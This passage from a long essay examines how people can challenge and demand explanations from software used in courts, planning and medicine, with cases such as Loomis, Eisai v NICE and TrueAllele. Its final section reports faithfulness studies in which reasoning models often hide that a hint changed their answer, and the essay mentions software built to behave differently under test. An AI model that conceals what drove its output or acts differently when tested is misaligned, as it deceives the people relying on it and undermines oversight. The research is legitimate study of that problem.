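| Lying | Designers built it to give false output, or it learned to | Read the code; compare output during tests with output in ordinary use |
| Ambiguity | Users misread what the output means | Ask the developer about definitions and thresholds |
| Forgetting | None, though people can lose or alter records | Examine logs and stored inputs |
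| Seeing or reasoning badly | Coding mistakes, poor assumptions, unsuitable data | Change the inputs; try cases with known answers; read the code; look at earlier outputs |

Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during pollution tests, which is about as close as a machine comes to lying. Ambiguous output is more common. A robbery victim who tells the police he is "damn sure" about a suspect may mean 80% sure, while a juror who never hears him questioned may take it to mean 99%. A diagnostic program that reports a cause of death as "most likely" creates the same problem. A correct reading can also mislead, as when someone puts a thermometer in front of an air-conditioning vent and presents the result as the room's temperature.

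### Five ways to question a machine

An opponent can read the source code that programmers wrote. This can reveal unknown mistakes, but it is slow and the results can be hard to use. In a New Jersey case about the Alcotest 7110, a device for measuring alcohol on the breath, an expert found 19,500 errors in the code and thought that nine of them could affect a reading, but he could not say with reasonable certainty that any of them had produced a false reading. The state's supreme court admitted the device's results as evidence but required changes to the program. Reading the code reveals even less about a large neural network, because its behaviour depends mainly on numbers it learned from data.

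Access to a working copy of the software is often more useful. An opponent can then try cases with known answers, or re-enter the facts of the case with one changed. Lawyers do something similar when they ask an expert a hypothetical question. Roth thinks such testing may matter as much as the code. The 2026 redraft of Rule 707 would have had judges consider whether the opponent could get access.

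A machine's earlier outputs, like a witness's earlier statements, can reveal contradictions. Federal prosecutors must give the defence their witnesses' earlier statements so that it can look for these, but two federal appeal courts have refused to treat computer output as a statement of this kind. Roth raises the possibility that lawmakers could require prosecutors to disclose every earlier run of DNA software on a sample. The murder case against Nick Hillary in New York shows why this could help. The district attorney tried more than one DNA program before finding one that included Hillary as a possible contributor to the sample. The judge excluded that program's results and acquitted him in 2016. A disagreement between two programs does not show which is wrong, but jurors who see only one result will not know that the programs disagreed.

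Finally, an opponent can question the developer. Some defendants argue that the programmer is the real witness behind the output. Roth rejects this, because a person who designed an instrument for detecting drugs in blood never saw the defendant's blood. The developer can still answer questions about the design, such as how strong a signal must be before the program counts it as a genetic marker rather than noise. Roth suggests written answers, or testimony to a scientific commission each time the software changes. A commission could question the developer more thoroughly than a defence lawyer could in an hour in court, and every later defendant could use the transcript.

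### What three courts required

Courts in Wisconsin, the Netherlands and England have each decided how much of this an affected party can demand.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court compared Eric Loomis with the defendant in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), whom a judge had sentenced to death based partly on information his lawyers never saw. Loomis argued that the secret weights in COMPAS put him in a similar position. The justices disagreed because he and the judge had the same assessment. It listed 21 questions with answers, including that he had been arrested 12 times, and he could have disputed any wrong answers. He could also have argued that other facts showed the score was inaccurate.

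Checking the answers can show only that an answer was wrong. If the true number of arrests had been two, Loomis could have pointed this out, but he could not have shown how far the mistake had raised his score. He also could not find out whether the tool gave too much weight to a correct number of arrests. His expert, David Thompson, could mainly tell the trial court that it lacked information, such as whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

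The Wisconsin justices relied on written warnings to deal with the rest. Besides the warnings about secrecy, local validation and race, judges must be told that such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change. (Whether warnings affect what judges do is a separate question.) The justices declined to judge the research on COMPAS. A 2007 review for California's prisons had found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, while the state's 2010 validation study found that the general reoffending scale met the conventional standard and the violence scale did not. The warnings therefore leave each trial judge to assess research that the seven justices felt unable to assess. Justice Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, since the lawyers on both sides could answer few of the court's questions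 about how the tool worked.

In its 2017 ruling on the nitrogen model AERIUS, the Dutch Raad van State warned that a partly automated decision can be a black box to the people it affects, who then argue against the authority on unequal terms. It therefore required the authorities to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculations in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. Objectors had to be able to assess this material, or have someone assess it for them, and dispute it with reasons. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to automated property valuations for tax.

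A weight in a risk score is surely a choice of this kind, so under the Dutch standard Loomis would have received what he asked for. Objectors get no money under that standard to hire a specialist who can understand a dispersion model. But anyone can run AERIUS's calculator online, so they can also see how changing the inputs affects the result.

The English case was about whether Eisai, which sold the Alzheimer's drug donepezil, could have a working copy of a spreadsheet model. NICE, which advises the health service on whether treatments are worth their cost, had drawn on the model when it recommended the drug for moderate disease but not for mild disease. It had given Eisai a read-only version, which the company could look at but could not run with different figures.

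Suppose that in such a model a drug costs £1,200 more per patient than ordinary care and adds the equivalent of 0.03 years of life in full health, which works out at £40,000 for each year gained. Adding the assumption that the drug saves £300 per patient by delaying a move to a care home lowers this to £30,000, which might change the recommendation. In a real spreadsheet the care-home assumption may affect hundreds of other cells, so the practical way to find its effect is to change it and recalculate.

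In *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that a fair consultation required NICE to release the fully executable version of its model. The court thought NICE's concerns about delay and confidentiality did not justify the disadvantage to companies trying to test something so central to the appraisal. It did not decide whether the model was right. NICE did not recommend the drug for mild disease until 2011, after a new appraisal.

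The three courts answered different legal questions. English law on consultation requires that people have enough information to respond intelligently before a decision, while Loomis had to show that a sentence already passed was unconstitutional. The output's importance also differed. The judge who sentenced Loomis said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, whereas NICE's model was central to its advice and AERIUS's figures could determine whether anyone assessed a farm's extra nitrogen. Public bodies controlled access to the Dutch and English models, but COMPAS belonged to a company that was not a party to the case.

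Ownership is less of an obstacle than it seems, because Wisconsin chose to buy COMPAS and could have made access for defendants a condition of the contract. The tool's developer also said that he had not designed it for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). It is hard to defend letting a drug company test an assumption about care homes when a man facing six years' confinement cannot test how much his arrests counted. The English standard seems the best of the three for software that is easy to rerun, provided that people also receive the explanation of its choices and assumptions that the Dutch standard requires.

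### The right to confront witnesses

Defendants at an American criminal trial have a Sixth Amendment right that Loomis did not have at sentencing, the right to be "confronted with the witnesses against" them. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court applied this right to "testimonial" statements, which are roughly those made to establish facts for a prosecution. If the person who made such a statement does not testify, prosecutors can generally use it only if that person is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them.

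Several later cases concerned laboratory tests. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn certificates to prove that a substance was cocaine, and the Supreme Court held that the analysts had to testify. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), prosecutors called an analyst who knew the laboratory's procedures but had not performed or observed the blood-alcohol test in question, and the Court held that this analyst's testimony was not enough. In *Williams v. Illinois* (2012), the Court allowed an expert to refer to another laboratory's DNA profile, but no majority agreed on the reason.

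*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) partly settled when a defendant can object to an expert relaying an absent analyst's statements. The analyst who tested the suspected drugs had left the laboratory, so prosecutors called a colleague, who gave his own opinion based on her notes and report. The Supreme Court held that if an expert relays an absent analyst's statements to support his opinion, and they support it only if they are true, he is presenting them as true. The defendant can then object if the statements are testimonial. The Court left Arizona's courts to decide whether these statements were.

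All of these cases concern what a person said about a test. In *Bullcoming*, Justice Sotomayor noted that the Court was not deciding whether prosecutors could introduce raw data from a machine. *Machine Testimony* reports that lower courts have mostly held that the confrontation right does not cover such output, including breath-test results and locations on Google Earth. Together, these rulings mean that the defence may be able to question an analyst who writes down a conclusion, but may have nobody to question if the laboratory automates that step. *Smith* makes the absent analyst's notes harder to use and so may increase the incentive to automate.

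Roth would extend the right of confrontation to some accusations produced by machines. She compares secret software with the sworn statements that English magistrates once took in private and prosecutors read out at trial. A defendant could not ask who had shaped those statements or what they left out. Since taking an oath or facing the defendant has no effect on software, she interprets confrontation as a right to test the source's credibility by whatever means work. Welton (2024) similarly rejects the judicial view that confronting machines is impossible or impractical, and argues that which rights are useful depends on the type of machine.

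The comparison with private statements is persuasive for software that the state commissions to accuse people, but less so for a mapping service that millions of people use for other purposes. Legislators could provide most of the same protection without deciding whether a program is a witness. Roth's *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* identifies the same gap for statements by absent people and information conveyed by animals, which suggests that the problem extends beyond software.

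### Two cases about the same DNA software

Laboratories use TrueAllele, made by the company Cybergenetics, to interpret samples that contain several people's DNA. The software compares two explanations of a sample by calculating a likelihood ratio:

P(sample | the defendant contributed) ÷ P(sample | someone else contributed instead)

The ratio depends on who else is assumed to have contributed to the sample. Suppose the sample would have a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the defendant contributed and 1 in a billion if an unrelated stranger did. The ratio is then one million. If the stranger is replaced by the defendant's brother, the probability might be 1 in 20,000, and the ratio would be only 20. A defence lawyer who suspects the brother needs the second calculation and will not get it by questioning an analyst who ran only the first.

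Very large likelihood ratios are also difficult to check. A laboratory can compare a measured alcohol concentration with the true one, but no one can look up the true ratio for a sample. Testers can still check some consequences of the ratios being right. For example, people who did not contribute to a sample should receive a ratio of 1,000 or more in at most one in 1,000 comparisons. Checking a ratio of five billion this directly would take billions of comparisons.

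In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a defendant awaiting trial for murder in New Jersey wanted the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program, before a hearing on its reliability. An appeals court held that he was entitled to the code and related development records under a protective order limiting who could see them and how they could be used. His experts had given specific reasons for needing the code, and reviews of other DNA programs had uncovered mistakes.

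New York's highest court reached a different result in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). John Wakefield, who had been convicted of murder, argued that he should have had TrueAllele's source code, both for the reliability hearing and to exercise his right to confront witnesses. The court rejected both arguments. It held that the code was not a witness, and that Wakefield had been able to cross-examine Mark Perlin, the software's creator. It also upheld the finding that TrueAllele was generally accepted, although Perlin had co-written most of the published validation studies. Judge Rivera agreed with the outcome but was much more critical of how little independent scrutiny the software had received. In 2019 a lower appeal court had also held that TrueAllele's code was not the source of a statement, but it left open whether an artificial intelligence system might someday count as one.

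The two cases differ partly because of their timing and arguments. The New Jersey judges were asking what Pickett's experts needed for an upcoming hearing, while much of the argument in *Wakefield* was about who the witness had been. *Pickett* deals better with coding mistakes. Perlin could explain his method and defend its assumptions, but cross-examination could not have made him reveal a mistake he did not know about.

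### The argument over trade secrets

Developers often resist requests for code by claiming that it is a trade secret. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeal court accepted such a claim for TrueAllele and overturned an order to disclose its code. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal courts should not recognise a privilege that lets companies withhold relevant evidence as a trade secret.

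She argues that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from taking valuable information unfairly, and a defendant is not a competitor. A judge can order the defence's experts to use the code only for the case and punish them if they leak it. Civil courts already do this when rival companies sue each other. A privilege to withhold the code adds little protection for honest developers, but it encourages companies to claim secrecy too readily and can deprive defendants of evidence when their liberty is at stake.

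Developers reply that an expert on the other side may work for a competitor or become one, and that a court order cannot make anyone forget what they have read. They also say disclosure is unnecessary. In one case, prosecutors argued that TrueAllele was not a black box because its basic principles had been published, and Cybergenetics has offered defendants limited access to the program without the code. On this view, what matters is whether the answers are right, and validation studies test that. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, which would take one person about eight and a half working years to read at ten lines an hour.

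The last point is a good reason not to treat code inspection as a complete remedy. But published principles do not show that programmers applied them correctly. In Queensland, a coding mistake in STRmix, a rival DNA program, changed the reported statistics in several cases, though generally by no more than a factor of ten. Validation studies can also miss a mistake that affects only certain kinds of sample. Wexler's argument is stronger, because a judge can limit inspection to the relevant parts of the code and exclude reviewers who work for a competitor. Developers would still bear some risk of a leak, but they sell their software to governments for use in prosecutions and can include that risk in the price.

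### What public defenders could and could not do

A right to inspect software helps only if the defence knows that someone used it. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in or with American public defence offices about software such as facial recognition and DNA programs.

Several defence lawyers thought that the police had hidden their use of facial recognition. As they described it, the software produces a list of possible matches from a photograph, an officer chooses one, and a witness then picks that person out of a set of photographs. Prosecutors present only the witness's identification at trial, so the defence usually cannot get a hearing on the software's reliability. The lawyer can cross-examine the witness, but the witness does not know how the suspect's photograph came to be in the set. In other cases, a laboratory report described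 the DNA analysis, but the lawyer did not recognise from the wording that software had produced the result.

Even defenders who knew about the software could find that important records did not exist. One asked a company for its bug reports and learned that it had none. Another said that officers had to keep only the first eight of about 200 facial recognition results, which makes it impossible to see who else the software returned. Some companies required experts to sign restrictive agreements. Read strictly, one agreement would have stopped an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's consent.

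Defenders who wanted a DNA program run with a different hypothesis usually had to ask the laboratory. Some found their laboratory helpful, but others said that laboratories told prosecutors about these requests or asked prosecutors for permission. Prosecutors could then learn the defence's strategy before trial, for example if a lawyer had asked for a calculation with the defendant's brother as the alternative source of the DNA.

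Defenders had more success when they could work with an expert, who helped them decide which documents to request, find possible flaws and explain those flaws to a judge. One defender said the difference between having experts in the office and not having them was "night and day". But few offices could afford their own experts, and many outside experts worked for vendors or the government.

When defenders were close to seriously challenging the software, prosecutors or companies sometimes withdrew its evidence, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal. This was often the best result for the client, whom a lawyer has to put first, but it meant that nobody learned whether the software was reliable, and the next defendant had to start again. The interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and Jin and Salehi did not interview prosecutors, laboratories or developers. But defenders have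 little reason to lie about a record being missing or an expert having to sign an agreement.

### A proposed right to change the inputs

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes giving affected people a right to test a system themselves. He distinguishes explaining a decision from enabling people to contest it. An applicant who learns that the system rejected her for a short credit history has an explanation, but she cannot check whether the system read her history correctly or would have treated another applicant the same way.

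Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal and regulatory cases from 19 countries. Among those that had ended, people with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while those without it succeeded in one of 11. This difference shows little about the effect of access. Stewart says it almost certainly reflects which cases people bring and pursue. He also coded the cases alone, and he counted borderline ones as having partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system. Claimants with strong cases are more likely to be able to do that, so his measure of access partly reflects how strong the case was. He presents Loomis as someone denied access, although Loomis had his scores and many of the answers behind them.

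The proposed right does not depend on these figures. Within 30 days of a harmful decision, a person could ask to use a test version of the system and submit up to 50 altered sets of inputs. The organisation would have to provide the same version that made the decision. Any of four results would give grounds for an appeal:

- A change that should not matter reverses the outcome.
- Such a change moves the person's ranking by more than 15 percentile points.
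- The person was within 10 percentile points of the threshold, and such a change moves them by more than 5.
- At least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination, such as lower scores for terms associated with age.

The organisation would then have to justify the difference, but the decision would not be reversed automatically. In criminal justice, people would have full access to this kind of testing.

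One of Stewart's cases shows how effective a single test can be. iTutorGroup, which hired online tutors, used software that rejected older applicants. According to the US employment discrimination agency's complaint, one rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth but otherwise identical details and was offered an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

The right to test a tool would be less useful in a case like Loomis's. A risk score should change when someone enters a different number of arrests, so a change alone does not show a fault. Loomis complained that he could not tell whether the tool weighted each factor correctly. Testing would have shown him the weights, but he would still have needed evidence about reoffending to argue that they were wrong.

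Stewart also says that the limit of 50 tests would prevent people from mapping how a system works, but this depends on the system. If a tool adds up 21 weighted answers and reports the exact total, 22 tests would reveal every weight, with one to set a baseline and one for each answer. Rounding the result to a scale of one to ten would partly hide the weights. A vendor with a simple formula therefore has reason to object, but a defendant has equally good reason to want the tests, and the case for keeping such a simple formula secret is weak.

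### Reruns, open questions and cost

Hypothetical questions are easier to put to software than to a person. If a lawyer asks a radiologist how she would have read a scan had the patient been 20 years younger, she already knows her first answer and may defend it. A tester can run a program on the same scan with only the age changed, as many times as necessary, without earlier runs affecting later ones. Some programs use random sampling and give slightly different results each time, but a tester can measure the variation by repeating the run.

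The results of a thorough test also apply to everyone else the program scores, so the test is worth far more overall than it is to a single defendant, who may be unable to pay for it. This is also a reason to keep the findings available when a case ends in a plea.

A person is easier to question when the lawyer does not know what is wrong. The lawyer can ask a radiologist whether anything about the scan made her hesitate, and she may mention that the patient moved. A risk tool gives no such warning unless its developers built one in, and a tester has to guess which inputs to change. Even 21 yes-or-no answers can be combined in more than two million ways. Changing inputs also cannot expose the effect of a fact that the program never asks about, such as whether a defendant completed a treatment programme. (A conversational model can respond to an open question, but whether its answer describes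 how it reached its output is another matter.)

These advantages of human witnesses are real but easy to exaggerate. An expert may be sincerely overconfident, and Roth observes that cross-examination does not seem to have helped in any of the wrongful convictions based on junk science. If someone could pay for a specialist to use the software, a defendant would often do better with a week's access to a working copy than with an hour to question a confident analyst.

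A state could reduce the cost by giving a copy of each version to a public testing office that both sides could use. The office would run the tests a defence lawyer requested without telling the prosecutor, so testing would no longer reveal the defence's strategy. It would publish any general fault it found once the case was over, so a plea deal would no longer keep those faults hidden. Vendors would have to accept this arrangement to sell to the state.

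## Whether machines owe better explanations than people

Someone with a working copy of a program can find out what it does with different inputs, but people who are detained or lose a planning permit usually also want to know the reasons for the decision. In 2018 a House of Lords committee said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. For neural networks, this might mean delaying deployment until someone found a way to explain them.

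### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that this asks more of software than of people. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People cannot show the mental processes behind their decisions. They can only give reasons, which may be inaccurate.
2. Courts and other institutions accept such reasons as a sufficient explanation.
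3. Software can supply something equivalent.
4. Nothing else about software justifies demanding more of it.
5. Therefore institutions should demand no more of it.

The relevant reasons are practical ones, which explain an action by someone's beliefs and desires. We can explain Mary's decision to stay at home on Saturday by saying that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, without mentioning her neurons. A judge's reasons for a sentence are longer but of the same type. Courts do not look much deeper, since higher courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of which witness was telling the truth. For software, the equivalent could be a list of factors and their influence. A motor insurer's program might report that a driver's experience lowered her predicted risk and her night trips raised it.

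### How well people report their own reasons

Zerilli and colleagues cite a review which found that pretrial publicity affects both judges and jurors, however hard they try to ignore it. They also cite research on anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen influences their judgment. In a well-known 2006 experiment, German legal professionals rolled dice to set the sentence a prosecutor demanded for a shoplifter, without knowing that the dice were loaded. Those who rolled a nine proposed an average sentence of almost eight months, compared with just over five months for those who rolled a three.

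Other defenders of the argument rely on "choice blindness". In a 2005 experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. They noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. Many explained a choice they had not made, and some praised earrings that only the woman they had rejected wore. In an older study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

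Zerilli and colleagues infer from a 1978 study that groups can accept a justification whatever its quality, but the study supports this only for small requests. Researchers asked people queuing for a photocopier to let them go first. With five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a bare request and 93% agreed when the researchers added "because I have to make copies", which is no reason. With 20 pages, only 24% agreed with or without those words, compared with 42% for a real reason, so people seem to listen more carefully when more is at stake.

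In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) accepts that people often misreport why they decided something, but thinks the first premise overlooks what they do next. Someone who gives a reason commits herself to it, and others will criticise her if her next decision contradicts it. When participants in the face experiment chose between the same photographs again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, when she really disliked his accent, is therefore more likely to consider experience next time.

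Peters contrasts this with software in which one program makes a prediction and another produces a simplified explanation of it. Suppose the first program uses ethnicity, but the second gives age as the reason because the two are correlated in the data. The explanation will remain wrong until a programmer notices, whereas a probation officer who cited age would tend to start using age.

This comes too late for the first applicant, who received a false reason. Peters also infers that people mostly act consistently with the reasons they give, because complaints about inconsistency are rare. But complaints may be rare because nobody compares the cases. Researchers who compared bail cases in Harris County found that even the same magistrate often decided similar cases differently.

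### Shared background, redesign and scale

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that software may be as transparent as people but denies that this is enough. Human opacity is stable and similar from person to person, so we know roughly what mistakes to expect, whereas the opacity of AI varies with each system's data and goals and changes quickly. Hill's most extreme example is an AI that fulfils a harmless instruction in a way that destroys humanity. A more ordinary worry is that software will find new ways to discriminate and hide them behind plausible reasons.

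If a probation officer calls a defendant settled because he has lived at one address for three years, the judge can assume that the address was not a prison. A program that counts months at an address might include time in prison. A short reason from a person therefore implies things that nobody needs to state. Research described in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, concludes that we overestimate how well we understand human decision-makers, but the judge's assumption requires only that the officer have ordinary common sense.

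Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who defend a double standard, dispute the third premise. They imagine an image classifier with 1,200 inputs, one for each pixel, whose decision that a picture shows a dog depends on a feature such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

Nobody can translate this formula into a belief about dogs. A second program could offer a readable approximation, but we could not check whether it captured what the feature represents. This objection is strong for programs that read scans but weak for COMPAS, whose inputs are answers to questions about arrests and employment. Where the objection does apply, demanding a fuller explanation may not help the affected person, because engineers can state the formula without knowing what it means.

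Günther and Kasirzadeh's better argument is against the fourth premise. In 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down. An explanation in terms of practical reasons would be that the software "believed" the nose was too high, but to prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that it relied on a single sensor. Engineers can change such a design, but they can't redesign a judge's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we are more responsible for how software decides than for how other people do, and should hold software to a higher standard.

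Zerilli and colleagues accept that a stricter standard would be justified if machines could do much better than people, but they knew of nobody who claimed that machines could be much more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh do claim this, at least about design. They apply the stricter standard by default, and allow it to be relaxed if it would keep a valuable but opaque system out of use. The two sides are closer than they appear, since both want decisions to be as transparent as they can be without sacrificing too much else.

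The 737 MAX also shows how software can repeat an error. Less than five months after the first crash, the same software contributed to another in Ethiopia that killed 157 people. Zerilli and colleagues answer that some human decisions also affect millions, such as a supreme court's rulings, so the standard should depend on the stakes and not on who decides. That is right in principle, but the human counterpart of a risk tool is usually a probation officer. If one officer in 100 counts prison as a settled address, the mistake will affect few defendants, and they may get a different officer next time. If the state's only risk tool makes the same mistake, it affects every defendant who has been in prison.

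### Accuracy and explanation in medicine

The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones could be "a lethal prejudice" in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London proposes that regulators limit each system to tasks on which its accuracy has been tested, and that they keep checking it.

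London applies this to a neural network that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They were, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct how it handled asthma. London replies that the network's prediction was right given normal care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs that care. His point about the prediction is fair, but the researchers had discovered the pattern by reading the rules of a simpler model built from the same data. A validation study that checked predictions only against deaths would have counted the pattern as a success.

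One objection to London is based on informed consent. A patient can agree to take lithium without knowing how it acts on the brain, as long as her doctor describes the likely benefits, the risks and the alternatives. But she may also ask why the doctor thinks she is ill. "The system flagged your scan, and it is right nine times out of ten" is an honest answer, but it gives her no reason to mention an old injury that might explain a mark on the scan. The objection matters less if a biopsy will confirm or rule out the illness before treatment.

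Another objection is that average accuracy does not reveal an error in a single case. A doctor who prescribes lithium can watch the patient's mood and stop the drug if it fails. A missed tumour may give no warning until it has spread. Suppose an opaque system is right in 92 of 100 cases and an explainable one in 90. If the explanations let doctors correct four of the second system's ten errors, and lead them to overrule it wrongly once, they will be right in 93 cases. If they correct two and wrongly overrule two, they will be right in only 90, and the opaque system is better. London's comparison should therefore be between doctors using each system. (How explanations affect what doctors do is a question for experiments.)

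Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer London differently. They argue that designers have a reason to build interpretable systems because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes. An accurate system can't help patients if doctors refuse to use it, though their refusal could itself be the prejudice London describes.

A hospital could also keep the black box and add a program that approximates it. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises critics' objection that the opaque function remains the basis of the decision. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* responds that even approximations can help clinicians understand a system and justify their use of it. They can, but if an approximation matches the system in 95% of cases, the doctor does not know which patients are in the other 5%.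 In a 2025 review of the debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all unexplainable medical AI.

### Four things called explanation

Lithium's mechanism and a patient's diagnosis call for different explanations, and people use the word for at least four things:

| What it explains | Whether a human expert gives it | Who mainly needs it |
|---|---|---|
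| How the system works in general | Partly: she can describe her training and method | The institution choosing the system, and anyone challenging it |
| Which inputs drove this output | Yes, though she may be mistaken | The decision-maker |
| What change would alter the output | Yes, if someone asks, but she is predicting her own behaviour | The affected person |
| What reasons justify the decision | She gives reasons for her advice | The affected person and any appeal court, who need it from the decision-maker |

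A judge needs to know which inputs affected a risk score, or she may give weight to a completed treatment programme that the score already counted. But an input can affect an output without justifying it. London mentions a hospital system that associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission. The association may improve predictions, but a doctor can't learn from it why patients return or how to prevent it. Knowing what change would alter an output can mislead in the same way, since skipping the test would not make anyone healthier.

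*Justifiability and AI* draws on a philosophical distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. A judge might be harsh because a burglar was rude to her, but the seriousness of the burglary might still justify the sentence. A list of the inputs that most influenced an algorithm's output is closer to a motivating reason, and whoever takes the decision has to supply the normative reasons.

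An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, therefore recommends that public bodies keep the existing human standard of explanation when they use AI. Under this standard, the agency remains fully responsible for the decision, and people can question it in ordinary language. The standard works well for the decision itself. A Dutch province that refuses a farm a permit should explain why more nitrogen would damage the bog, whether or not software helped write the letter. But the farmer may also dispute the nitrogen figure, and he cannot learn from a letter in ordinary language how the model produced it.

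Explanations of how software works and what drove its output should meet a higher standard than explanations of human judgment, because the software's owners can often supply this information and its errors repeat. The decision-maker has the duty to justify the decision, and using software should not make that duty stricter or weaker.

### Systems that state their reasons

Conversational models can produce all four kinds of explanation on request. Many also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several tests of faithfulness, such as asking for the answer without reasoning or replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.

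In another test, in 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer for a given question. One hint stated that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, another AI model checked its reasoning for an acknowledgement that the answer depended on the hint.

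It did so in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not clearly more faithful. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for the earlier conversation. The result for the professor is worrying for hospitals, because doctors may well tell a model what a senior colleague thinks.

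These percentages depend heavily on the method. A procedure that first searched for telltale phrases gave an overall rate of 82.6% and a rate of 97.3% for the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its earlier result, probably in part because his hints were more explicit.

By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may omit it simply because they are short. In either case, a doctor or court that saw only the answer would seldom learn about the hint.

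A model's stated reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to get the answer, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this. The steps of a difficult dose calculation are therefore better evidence of how a model reached its result than a paragraph explaining why a defendant seems dangerous. However, the paper also reports that models can keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

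Developers may be able to train models to give more faithful accounts of how they reach their answers. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change a factor identified as decisive in a model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. It proposes training models to pass such tests, and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) presents a training method with a similar aim. This strengthens the argument from redesign, because a hospital can ask a vendor for a more faithful model but has no comparable way to improve a consultant's self-knowledge.

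### Whether a fluent answer is an expert's explanation

None of this shows that models are worse than people at reporting what influenced them. The shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings, while most of the models in Young's study acknowledged most of the hints that changed their answers. The experiments can't be compared directly, though, because the hints were explicit statements and nobody had drawn the shoppers' attention to the position.

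Peters's point about commitment also applies differently to these models than to the paired programs he had in mind. A model that writes its reasons before answering can be influenced by them, but this influence normally ends with the conversation. A probation officer who tells a judge on Monday that age matters may remember saying so on Thursday, whereas a model usually assesses Thursday's defendant with no record of what it wrote on Monday.

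A model's fluent explanation should not count as evidence of how it reached its output, and courts would be unwise to treat a human expert's account that way either. The expert's account is valuable because others can check it as an argument and hold her to it. A model's explanation can also be a good argument. If the explanation for a suggested diagnosis is a low potassium level, a doctor who checks the blood test and a textbook can adopt the reason as her own, and she then has to defend it.

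If a model's explanation is supposed to show what drove its output, someone has to test it. Suppose a model attributes its high estimate of a defendant's risk to his 12 arrests. His lawyer can ask again in several new conversations, changing only the number of arrests, to two. If the estimate hardly moves, the explanation was wrong. If it falls as the explanation implied, and the model's explanations pass the same test in many other cases, a court would have better evidence for them than it has for most experts' accounts of their own reasoning. The redraft of Rule 707 would let strong validation studies make up for a missing explanation. Courts should not accept an untested explanation, however fluent, in place of those studies.

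## What happens when people receive the advice

Courts and regulators often treat software more leniently when a person makes the final decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges read COMPAS scores because it assumed that judges who had been warned about the scores would weigh them against other facts. EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and American law leaves some medical software unregulated if doctors can check its recommendations. These rules work only if people notice wrong outputs and don't follow them. Researchers can test this by showing the output to some decision-makers and not to others, or by making it wrong on purpose.

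### Relying too much, too little or selectively

A doctor overrelies on a system if she follows a wrong output that she had the evidence to reject, and underrelies on it if she rejects correct outputs that she had good reason to accept. Reliance can also be selective, as when a judge accepts high risk scores for black defendants but finds excuses for white defendants with the same scores. The same person can do all three with the same system, so we can't learn much about how well she uses it from how often she agrees with it.

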